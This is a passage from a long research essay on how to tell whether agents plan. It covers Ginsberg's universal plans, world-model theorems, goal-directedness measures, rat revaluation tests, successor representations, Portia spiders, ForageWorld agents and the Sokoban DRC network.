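*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) printed Ginsberg's article with replies from David Chapman and Schoppers and a closing response from Ginsberg. Chapman described Blockhead, a program that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. Its design followed that of Pengi, which he and Philip Agre had written earlier to play a video game. He also cited a result about vision, where a circuit with no memory and no limits on its possible inputs would need exponentially many components. With a little memory, the number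 needed is proportional to the number of pixels. Schoppers argued mainly that real planning problems have regularities that a compact plan can exploit, so an average over arbitrary functions is a poor guide to them.

The replies seem right about structure, for a reason found in Ginsberg's own article. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so he had to ask whether his count also proved planning impossible. He thought it didn't, because people manage to work out what to do and the environment is somewhat predictable. But if a compact planner can make the right choices, those choices have a compact description, so they are not among the typical functions in the count. In that case, the count can't show that every fast heuristic for making them must be enormous.

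Planners still have one advantage. Ginsberg assumed that his circuits respond instantly, but a planner can be smaller because it takes time to compute and reuses the same gates. Some problems may have a short search procedure but no short rule that gives the answer at once.

Ginsberg's conclusion was also milder than the dispute suggests. He said that when something unlikely happened, a robot would have to plan afresh or be limited by its design, but he did not deny that designers could prepare it for all the reasonably likely contingencies. Nilsson proposed making some entries in the table "plan", so that the robot could combine prepared responses with fresh planning. Unlikely situations are therefore the most informative for testing a trained network.

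### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long-term goals must have an accurate transition model encoded in its policy. The result applies to any architecture and training method.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe the current state, and that it can reach any state from any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time. The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far, and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.

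A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as visiting the mail room and then the charging station, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, Richens and colleagues can compute an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

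|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a delivery robot gets up a slippery ramp on 70% of its attempts, and δ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true probability. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.7 points. Estimates for rare transitions can still be poor, because the error may be large compared with a very small P.

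The experimenter extracts the model by making the agent choose between bets. The robot must try the ramp 100 times, returning to the bottom after each attempt, and it can bet either that it will get up the ramp at most r times or that it will get up more than r times. A competent robot bets on "more" when r is 10 and on "at most" when r is 95. As the experimenter raises r, the robot switches bets near 70, which gives an estimate of about 70% for the probability that an attempt succeeds. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model.

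The requirement for depth is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random experience, and each failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n that the agents could handle increased.

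This is strong evidence that a very general agent could not get by on habits that contain no information about consequences, but it isn't evidence of search. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Block's construction shows why the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose an engineer computes the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth, and stores the results in an enormous table. If an experimenter then runs the same bets on the table, its outputs switch at the same values of r and give the same probabilities. The table contains the ramp's 70% in the way that a railway timetable contains the speeds of the trains. Someone can calculate the figure from the entries, but looking up an action never involves that calculation.

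Li and colleagues would not say that the table has a world model, because they ask whether a system's computation uses a representation of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues ask only what information the policy determines.

The theorem also has limited bearing on detours, because it covers new goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed, and a closed corridor changes the rules. An agent could satisfy every assumption and still drive into the barrier, because the model in its policy describes the building before the corridor closed. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The proof also does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as most robots and software agents do.

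### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of a system's behaviour. A device description lists which outputs follow which inputs. In an agent description, the system has a specified goal and usually takes the best action towards it. The observer starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely, calculates the probability of the recorded behaviour under each, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

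The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by far more. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

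An agent in this sense doesn't have to plan. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plays at a high level even without its usual search. Orseau and colleagues call the network "entirely reactive", but the simplest description of its behaviour is that it wants to win.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a possible goal U, they imagine agents at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level they take the policy that is as random as it can be while still achieving that much of U. The score is the accuracy with which the best of these model policies predicts the system's decisions, compared with guessing:

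MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/N) ) ].

π is the system's policy and π′ is one of the model policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes in situation s, and N is the number of options. E is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same. The average logarithm of the probabilities that policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does one that always avoids it, because the score reflects how systematically behaviour depends on the goal, whether the mouse pursues or avoids it.

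The formula depends on the system only through its policy π. If a planner and a lookup table take each action with the same probability in every situation, they get the same score. A perfect mouse gets 0.69 whether it pictures the result of each move or just turns towards the smell. The method of Orseau and colleagues also fails to distinguish the planner from the table, for the same reason. Any score computed from the policy alone must give equal policies equal values, so a better formula would not solve the problem.

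MEG scores can differ when behaviour differs, but they only cover the situations a system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the usual conditions. They also expect that reverse-engineering a network could have advantages over measuring behaviour, though in 2024 they considered it less practical.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In an experiment on a grid of 40 squares, the scores of policies that were optimal for a goal region fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well anyway. Success at an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a system is aiming at it.

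### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

To use MEG, a researcher must choose which variables the goal may concern, and that choice can completely change the score. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal may concern its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

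Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their account, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model the researcher chose, not a property of the system itself.

An agent's behaviour can leave its goal unclear, a problem Scheffler raised with the example of a cat and a bowl of cream. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If two mice compete for one piece, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

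Looking inside the system doesn't help, in their view, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system, as when a mouse that has learned to look for cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. To support this argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance.

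That experiment is the weakest part of the case. The networks sorted data points and did not act in an environment, so calling their tasks goals is a stretch. The classifiers were also given only weights and no activations, so their failure is little evidence about whether a network has a plan for its present situation.

The point about vagueness is much stronger, but MacDermott and colleagues have already accepted a good deal of it. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals, and say that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. This answers the objection about the grid without cheese, where the score is zero because the mouse's movements provide no evidence about its goals. Orseau and colleagues make the concession in their subtitle, which calls their definition of agency "relative".

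The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective once someone has made that choice. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone on the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the environment will compute the same MEG for the same policy. The hypotheses they compare also make predictions that can turn out false. For example, a mouse that wants only to relieve its hunger should lose interest in the cheese after a large meal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a modest version of this reply, in which the measures are useful as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

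The argument also applies less to planning than to goals. We may never settle whether a Sokoban network's goal is to solve the level, to put boxes on targets or to collect the reward that follows. Choosing among these goals would not tell us whether the network encodes its next ten pushes before making them, or whether changing that encoding changes the pushes.

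## Behavioural tests that change the goal or the world

An experimenter who can't look inside a system can try to put it in a situation that its stored answers don't cover, as the closed corridor did for the table robot. The experimenter can make the goal less valuable or change what the available actions lead to, then check whether the system's choices change before it gets any new practice. Psychologists have run such revaluation tests on rats for more than forty years, and many of the problems they met also arise with neural networks.

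### Rats and levers

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) applies the two criteria for goal-directed action that psychologists including Cecilia Heyes, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine helped to establish. A rat that presses a lever for food meets both if it presses less when it no longer wants the food and also presses less when pressing no longer makes food more likely.

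Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe the usual test of value, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that releases food pellets and to push open a flap to get them. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by making it ill after it eats them. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used the second method, with sugar pellets and injections of lithium chloride. The rat then gets the lever back, and the experimenter compares its rate of pressing with that of rats whose food kept its value.

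The rat gets no food during this final test. If it did, it could learn from eating the food that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a cached value would fall through ordinary learning. Withholding food also discourages pressing, but it does so in both groups.

After moderate training, rats with devalued food press the lever less than rats whose food has not been devalued. After much longer training they often press just as much, and psychologists call such responses habits. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that this insensitivity appears only while the experimenter withholds the food. Once pressing delivers the devalued pellets, heavily trained rats stop about as quickly as moderately trained ones, so a test that delivered food would not have shown the difference between them.

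The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the food alone and changes what pressing does. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, explains it with two probabilities, which give the effect of the action as

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever and no chance otherwise, so the difference, ΔP, is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets until a second without a press also has a 5% chance. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but ΔP is now zero and the rat has no reason to press. Goal-directed animals then press less, as Hammond showed in 1980. If free pellets become even more likely, pressing makes food less likely, and responding falls faster. Weakening the link between one action and its outcome doesn't affect other actions.

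But a gradual decline in pressing is weak evidence of planning, because the rat experiences the new schedule while its behaviour changes. A learner that caches the values of pressing and waiting would also press less as its estimate for waiting rose. An immediate change is much harder to explain with cached values.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. Balleine and Dezfouli object that calling every insensitive response a habit treats a null result as a positive finding. The animal may instead be confused or forgetful, or may fail to connect what it knows about the action with what it now wants.

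The agent may also not know that the outcome has lost its value. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry and were tested when no longer hungry. They pressed as much as hungry rats unless they had eaten the pellets in that state before the test. Whether rats need this experience depends on the action. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which rats immediately made fewer visits to the food flap but pressed the lever less only after they had tasted the food again.

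Daw and colleagues explain this mixture by proposing that animals have one controller that searches ahead and another that uses stored values, and that the one with the more reliable estimate determines the action. Search should be more reliable near the food, where there are fewer steps to predict, and stored values should become more reliable with practice. A single animal could therefore plan one action in a sequence and perform another from habit. A neural network might be similarly mixed, and a test result would then apply only to the choice tested.

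In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) adapted the devaluation test for 90 people online. Participants made 200 choices between pictures that could lead to gold or silver coins, and each choice cost one cent. The experimenters then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless, and hid the results of the next 20 choices. People who had earlier taken account of where each picture usually led were better at giving up the worthless coins. A tendency to repeat whatever had just paid off was unrelated to success.

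These results connect the devaluation test with using a transition model, but they don't show that people searched through the model. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that behaviour based on a successor representation would also look goal-directed in such tests.

### Swapping the rewards or the routes

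A small example shows how to distinguish a successor representation from forward search. State 1 leads to state 3, then state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4, then state 6, which gives a reward of 1. The learner experiences both sequences until it knows them well, then chooses whether to start at state 1 or state 2. Future rewards count in full, so state 1 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 1.

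Before the test, the experimenter makes one of two changes. In the reward swap, the reward becomes 1 in state 5 and 10 in state 6. In the transition swap, the rewards stay the same, but state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. The learner discovers the change by starting several times from states 3 and 4, without revisiting states 1 or 2. After either change, the right choice is to start at state 2.

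Consider first the temporal-difference learner, with its one stored value per state. After each step from s to s′, its update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R(s′) + V(s′) − V(s) ],

where α is the learning rate and R(s′) is the reward on arrival. The values in this rule exclude any reward already received on entering the state, so V is zero at the two final states. With enough practice after either swap, V(3) falls to 1 and V(4) rises to 10. But no step has left state 1 or state 2, so V(1) is still 10 and V(2) is still 1. The learner starts at 1. A bare response table with the entry "start at 1" makes the same mistake.

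Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation and showed that a learner can acquire it with a similar updating method. *Reward Bases* writes the stored map M as a sum of the chances of being in each state now, after one step, after two steps and so on:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, I counts the present state, and γ (here 1) is the weight on each further step.

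Before any change, the rows of M for the two starting states are

M(1, ·) = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)
M(2, ·) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1).

The first row counts one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5. The reward swap changes the list of rewards from (0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 10). Multiplying each row by the new list gives V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, so the learner correctly starts at state 2.

After the transition swap, the learner corrects its rows for states 3 and 4 through practice. The row for state 3 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), since that state now leads to 6. But the learner updates a state's row only when it leaves that state, so the row for state 1 still counts a visit to 5. V(1) therefore stays at 10 and V(2) at 1, and the learner chooses wrongly.

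After the transition swap, a forward searcher combines the old step from 1 to 3 with the new step from 3 to 6 and finds a reward of 1. The route from 2 through 4 to 5 gives a reward of 10.

| Learner | Values of states 1 and 2 after the reward swap | Values after the transition swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
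| Forward search | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

The successor representation also fails after some changes of reward. Suppose state 4 in the original arrangement has another exit, to a state 7 with no reward. The learner always takes the exit to state 6, so M(2, 7) is zero. The experimenter then puts a reward of 20 in state 7 and lets the learner find it by starting from state 4. A searcher now values state 2 at 20, but the successor representation multiplies the new reward by zero and still values state 2 at 1. Researchers call this policy revaluation because the best action at a later state has changed.

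### How people perform

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after a swap of either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 games in which they watched sequences of pictures leading to rewards. The researchers swapped the rewards in eight games, swapped the transitions in eight and changed nothing in four. At the end of each game, participants rated which starting picture led to more reward.

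People changed their preferences more after reward swaps than after transition swaps (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but both swaps produced much larger changes than the control games. A successor representation alone should have failed completely after transition swaps, and a searcher should have handled both equally well. A model combining the two fitted the ratings. People also took longer to answer after transition swaps, as expected if they sometimes had to search.

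Another explanation is that people search but learn about changed transitions more slowly than about changed rewards. Suppose a searcher's estimates have moved only 40% of the way to the new transitions. The searcher expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 from state 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 from state 2, so it chooses wrongly despite planning.

The second experiment addressed this possibility by adding policy revaluation, where people only had to learn about a reward. The 88 participants moved through the rooms of a castle. Their odds of switching to the new best first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. A successor representation would explain the difficulty with policy revaluation, but slow learning about transitions wouldn't.

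Musial and colleagues found a different pattern with a larger task of ten states. They compared heavier and lighter drinkers in a virtual bar and a virtual apartment. The most relevant group here is the 130 lighter drinkers who looked for cash in the apartment. They adapted about as well to policy revaluation as to changed rewards, but after transition changes they switched no more often than when no switch was needed. They also answered faster after transition changes than after reward changes (529 milliseconds versus 576), whereas people in the 2017 experiment had answered more slowly after transition changes.

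An ordinary successor representation can't explain the success with policy revaluation, but one that assumes random choices can. In the example with state 7, it would give each exit from state 4 a probability of one half, so the value of state 2 would become 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5, just above the 10 available from state 1. A version of this model fitted people's choices somewhat better than a search model that learns slowly about transitions, but Musial and colleagues say their data can't clearly distinguish the two. Failing a transition test therefore doesn't show that a system isn't planning, unless the experimenter has checked that it learned the change.

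### Replay before the test

Cached values can also change while the learner waits for the test. Suppose the learner with one value per state remembers its old steps from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. After the reward swap, practice has already brought V(3) to 1 and V(4) to 10. If the learning rate is one half, replaying each old step once gives

V(1) = 10 + ½(1 − 10) = 5.5
V(2) = 1 + ½(10 − 1) = 5.5.

A second replay gives V(1) = 3.25 and V(2) = 7.75, so the learner now starts at 2. The same replays work after the transition swap, because V(3) and V(4) have changed by the same amounts. The simplest of the three learners can therefore pass both tests.

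People may do something similar. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigated this with 24 participants who played thieves choosing which buildings to rob. They learned a two-stage route to the money, then encountered changes at the second stage, and later chose again from the beginning. Russek and colleagues cite evidence that a distracting task at the moment of choice doesn't impair reward revaluation, which suggests that people can do much of the necessary computation earlier or that they need little of it. They also cite evidence that extra time before the decision helps people in tasks resembling policy revaluation.

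A test for decision-time planning has to control what happens between the change and the choice, because replay in that interval isn't decision-time planning. With animals, an experimenter can shorten the interval or fill it with another task, but can't stop the brain from working.

Experimenters have much more control with a neural network. Freezing the weights prevents ordinary learning, and presenting the change in the same input as the choice leaves no time for replay beforehand. A network that carries activations from one step to the next also needs the second precaution, because it could revise its stored estimates in those activations while the weights stay fixed. Researchers have used a different manipulation on the Sokoban network, giving it extra thinking time before its first move.

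If a network responds correctly to a change in the goal or the world that arrives together with the choice, it either computed the consequences at that moment or already had a response suited to that change. The experimenter still has to rule out the second possibility.

### Training that already includes the change

Developers often train agents on many goals and many maps. The agent receives the current goal and map, or observations from which it can infer them, so a changed goal may be another familiar input. In the six-state example, the rewards can be original or swapped, and so can the transitions. A table with one entry for each of the four combinations can therefore give the right start in every case. A system with this table passes both tests on its first attempt, without search or replay.

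Keeping one situation out of training isn't always enough to expose a shortcut. Suppose a network is trained on the original arrangement, the reward swap and the transition swap, but never on both swaps together. It could get all three right with the rule "start at 1 unless something has changed". When both swaps occur, they cancel out, because state 1 leads through 3 to 6, which now has a reward of 10. Lookahead therefore gives 1 as the right start, but the rule gives 2. Testing the network on new pictures with only one swap would not reveal this shortcut.

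A sound test needs a situation that is absent from training and in which plausible shortcuts would give different answers from lookahead. Some researchers rename the objects in planning problems to try to stop language models from relying on familiar answers, but the old solution may still work if only the names change.

For a delivery robot, an experimenter could use the training records to find combinations of destinations and closed corridors that the robot never met. The experimenter could then compute the first turn given by each heuristic the robot is likely to use, such as following the old route, heading towards the destination or avoiding every corridor near a closure. The useful test cases are those in which all these heuristics give the wrong turn. Some cases should change the destination and others the corridors, since a successor representation may handle a new destination without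 search.

The experimenter would then freeze the robot's weights, reveal the closure at the junction where it has to choose, and record its first turn without giving it any reward. A separate trial beside the closed corridor would show whether the robot had registered the closure. Momennejad and colleagues made a similar check by asking people which middle states they preferred, and Gillan and colleagues by letting people collect coins freely after one kind lost its value. Closing an irrelevant corridor would be a control, because a confused robot might change its route even when the closure didn't affect it.

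One correct turn is weak evidence of planning, because a robot that guesses between two exits is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all ten of ten independent trials is 1 in 1,024. But a robot that gets all ten right may still be using a compact learned rule that works beyond its training set, rather than planning.

### The detours of *Portia*

These difficulties also arise in the debate about *Portia*, a hunting spider that takes detours to its prey. Okasha follows an account on which the spider uses a rule about horizontal lines and doesn't plan. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) argue in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that it does plan.

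In the experiment described most fully, each spider climbed a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from prey spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and shallow water surrounded the apparatus. To reach the lures without getting wet, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them to the start of the correct walkway. Once it had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Of 266 spiders, 251 (94%) chose the correct walkway. Each had only one trial and no previous experience of the apparatus.

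*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar experiment with 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, in which the spiders could no longer see the prey by the time they reached the walkways. All 15 species performed better than chance.

These results are hard to explain if the spider only steers by the sight of its prey, and trial and error in the apparatus can't explain them. However, the spider could be applying a rule about lines while it is still on the tower. Its gaze might follow a walkway back from the prey to the pole where the walkway begins. The spider would then only have to remember that pole and walk towards it.

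*Scene analysis in the natural environment* reports that *Portia* repeatedly fixes its main eyes on objects around it before it climbs down. In the experiment with 15 species, spiders seemed to concentrate on the start of the correct path during their descent. Both observations are as consistent with remembering a pole as with planning a route. Remembering the pole would involve more than reacting to the present view, because the memory guides a later choice, but it wouldn't require the spider to predict and compare the outcomes of different routes.

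Cross and colleagues stress that the ability is innate, and rightly say that innate behaviour can be flexible. But the problem of broad training remains even if a spider has had no training in its lifetime, because natural selection has acted on *Portia*'s ancestors in many arrangements of branches and webs and may have favoured a rule that works in most of them. Cross and colleagues classify *Portia* as what Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, which forms plans before it acts, rather than a Darwinian creature, whose solutions come from natural selection. But a Darwinian creature could also succeed in a single new maze.

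But *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should base their starting hypothesis on what they know about an animal's anatomy and way of life, rather than assume that the simpler explanation is right. Jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory compared with most arachnids, and *Portia* hunts prey with very varied behaviour. The paper takes these facts as reasons to expect complex cognition.

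Experiments that vary something other than the line of the walkway would help more. Cross and colleagues cite work in which *Portia*'s detours depended on the danger of attack by the prey and on whether a more direct path was available. A rule about horizontal lines doesn't explain those choices by itself. Its defenders would have to add more rules, and experimenters could then look for cases where following all of them would lead the spider along the wrong route.

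### Reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can first try a test on artificial agents whose algorithms they know. Musial and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner in their ten-state task, using 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor. They expected a learner with a successor representation to cope better with changed rewards than with changed transitions or policies. Learners that used stored values or ordinary forward search never showed this pattern, but the successor representation learner showed it only when it discounted the future heavily. With weaker discounting, it failed in every revaluation condition, including the one with changed rewards. An agent's settings can therefore make one algorithm look like another.

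Passing a reward test is also limited evidence that an artificial agent plans, because engineers have extended the successor representation to help agents transfer what they learn between tasks with different rewards.

Evidence from more complicated agents is often less direct. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built an environment called ForageWorld to study planning and memory in agents trained with model-free methods. The agent lives in an arena of 96 × 96 squares but sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It eats cows, which wander from particular places and become scarce as it eats them, so it has to leave a patch and come back later. The main agent was a recurrent network with 512 memory units, trained for 3 billion steps in newly generated arenas.

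With its weights frozen, the agent first explored arenas it had never seen in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. It tended to return to patches it had visited recently and to those where it had met fewer predators, seen more cows and eaten less often. An agent without recurrent memory did much worse and often got stuck in small loops.

These results show that the agent uses memory to choose between distant places, which a purely reactive policy couldn't do. But it may not predict what will happen on the way. It could instead be using a learned rule to score each remembered patch on cows, predators and recency, then heading for the patch with the highest score. The arenas were new, but the agent had trained on a huge number of others generated in the same way, so the kinds of choice were familiar.

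Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders to read the agent's position from its internal state. The decoders predicted positions 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a simple baseline, but only for agents that had also been trained to report their current position. For agents without that additional training, the decoders did no better than chance, although these agents moved in much the same way and did worse only in large arenas.

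The decoder may also be predicting the agent's future position from its present one. The agent often returned to its starting point, so when it was far to the east, it was likely to be further west later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like", which fairly describes what these measurements establish.

A revaluation test in ForageWorld could put a wall across the direct route to a patch the agent remembers. The shorter way round would first lead away from the patch, and the agent would have seen the relevant parts of the arena before the wall appeared. To choose the correct side at once, the agent would have to combine its memory of the arena with the new obstacle. If it followed a rule of always taking the side nearer the patch, it would go the wrong way.

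## The Sokoban network: from thinking time to weights

The evidence about ForageWorld agents comes from their behaviour and a few decoders. Research on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has gone much further. It began with behavioural tests in 2019 and moved on to probes and interventions. By 2025, researchers could explain from the network's weights how it builds many of the routes it follows.

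Each level in these experiments is a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge and inside, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level impossible to solve, and a box that reaches its target too early may block the way for another.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that most later work examines has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. We can picture its memory as a stack of 96 maps of the board, which are called channels. A layer updates each square by combining its values with those of the eight squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, and each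 run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move. Each layer also receives a rough summary of the whole board, but detailed information spreads only one square per update.

This design has no built-in rules of Sokoban or search procedure. The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing a level, and penalized it slightly for every move.

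### The behavioural criteria of 2019

Guez and colleagues noted that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate such deliberation almost perfectly, and measured planning by its effects instead. They expected a planner to generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time to think. Compiled lookahead that does these things well enough counts as planning by this standard.

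The DRC generalised well. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, and a network designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance dropped by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. The DRC also needed less data than the smaller version. After training on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for the smaller version.

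These results show that the network learned something general and didn't just memorise levels, which it had too little capacity to do anyway, but they don't show that it looks ahead. A rule against pushing boxes into corners is general too, and a network could learn it from fairly few levels. The ResNet's 96% also shows that high scores on new levels don't require any computation that continues from one move to the next.

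### Extra time to think

To test whether extra thinking time helps the network, experimenters hold the player still for several steps at the start of a level. The network keeps updating its memory while it sees the same board, so it does more computation without getting new information. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten such steps improved the DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

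This result is more interesting because of how the levels were chosen. Guez and colleagues generated the medium set by discarding every level that a one-layer DRC could solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped before each move. The set therefore contains only levels on which quick reactions to the current board had failed.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network for two billion steps and repeated the test. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, which probably means percentage points, since they calculate a closely related effect by subtracting one success rate from another. The network solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking time, so the gain would take it to about 81%. Adding more steps didn't help much, and beyond about 16 the success rate dropped slightly. The effect of thinking time varied greatly between levels. The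 network solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 steps to solve another.

The extra time seems to prevent hasty moves. In levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. With them, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. In one level, the network without thinking time pushed a box into a position that cut another off from its target. With thinking time, it delivered the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

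Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends whichever partial solution seems likely to lead to the shortest full one. In their main text, they reported no correlation between how many positions A* examines on a level and how much thinking time the network needs, though they mentioned a weak one in an appendix. They concluded that the network works differently from A*.

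### Pacing

The trained network often gets extra time on its own by walking the player in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Each step reduces the reward, so pacing looks like a mistake that training should have removed.

The network made 13,702 recorded loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five moves. During the loops, the plan that a probe read from the network improved about 60% faster per step than at similar times in other episodes. Six forced thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of this work, reports that 82% of loops disappeared when the network got an equal number of thinking steps just before it would have started one.

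In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an extra action that let the player stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As this penalty shrank, the network used the action more often, while the total number of steps in loops stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pacing survived training because the delay was worth the penalty.

It doesn't follow that the network decides to take more time. A probe trained to tell whether the player was in a loop did poorly, which suggests that the network doesn't represent its own pacing. The network could produce the same behaviour by following a simple learned rule to keep moving but not push anything until one direction has a strong enough signal.

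### What thinking time can show

If extra thinking time helps, the network's choice must depend on a computation that continues over several steps, because a policy that computes its whole answer in a single pass would give the same answer each time it processed the same board. But many multi-step computations don't involve planning. In the DRC, information about a distant wall needs several updates to reach the player's square, so even a rule that only reacts to walls might work better after a pause.

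A system can also have a plan and fail the test. The ResNet can't use thinking steps because it starts from scratch at every move. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the ResNet's future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% they got for the DRC. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses.) In the ResNet, the plan forms layer by layer within a single pass.

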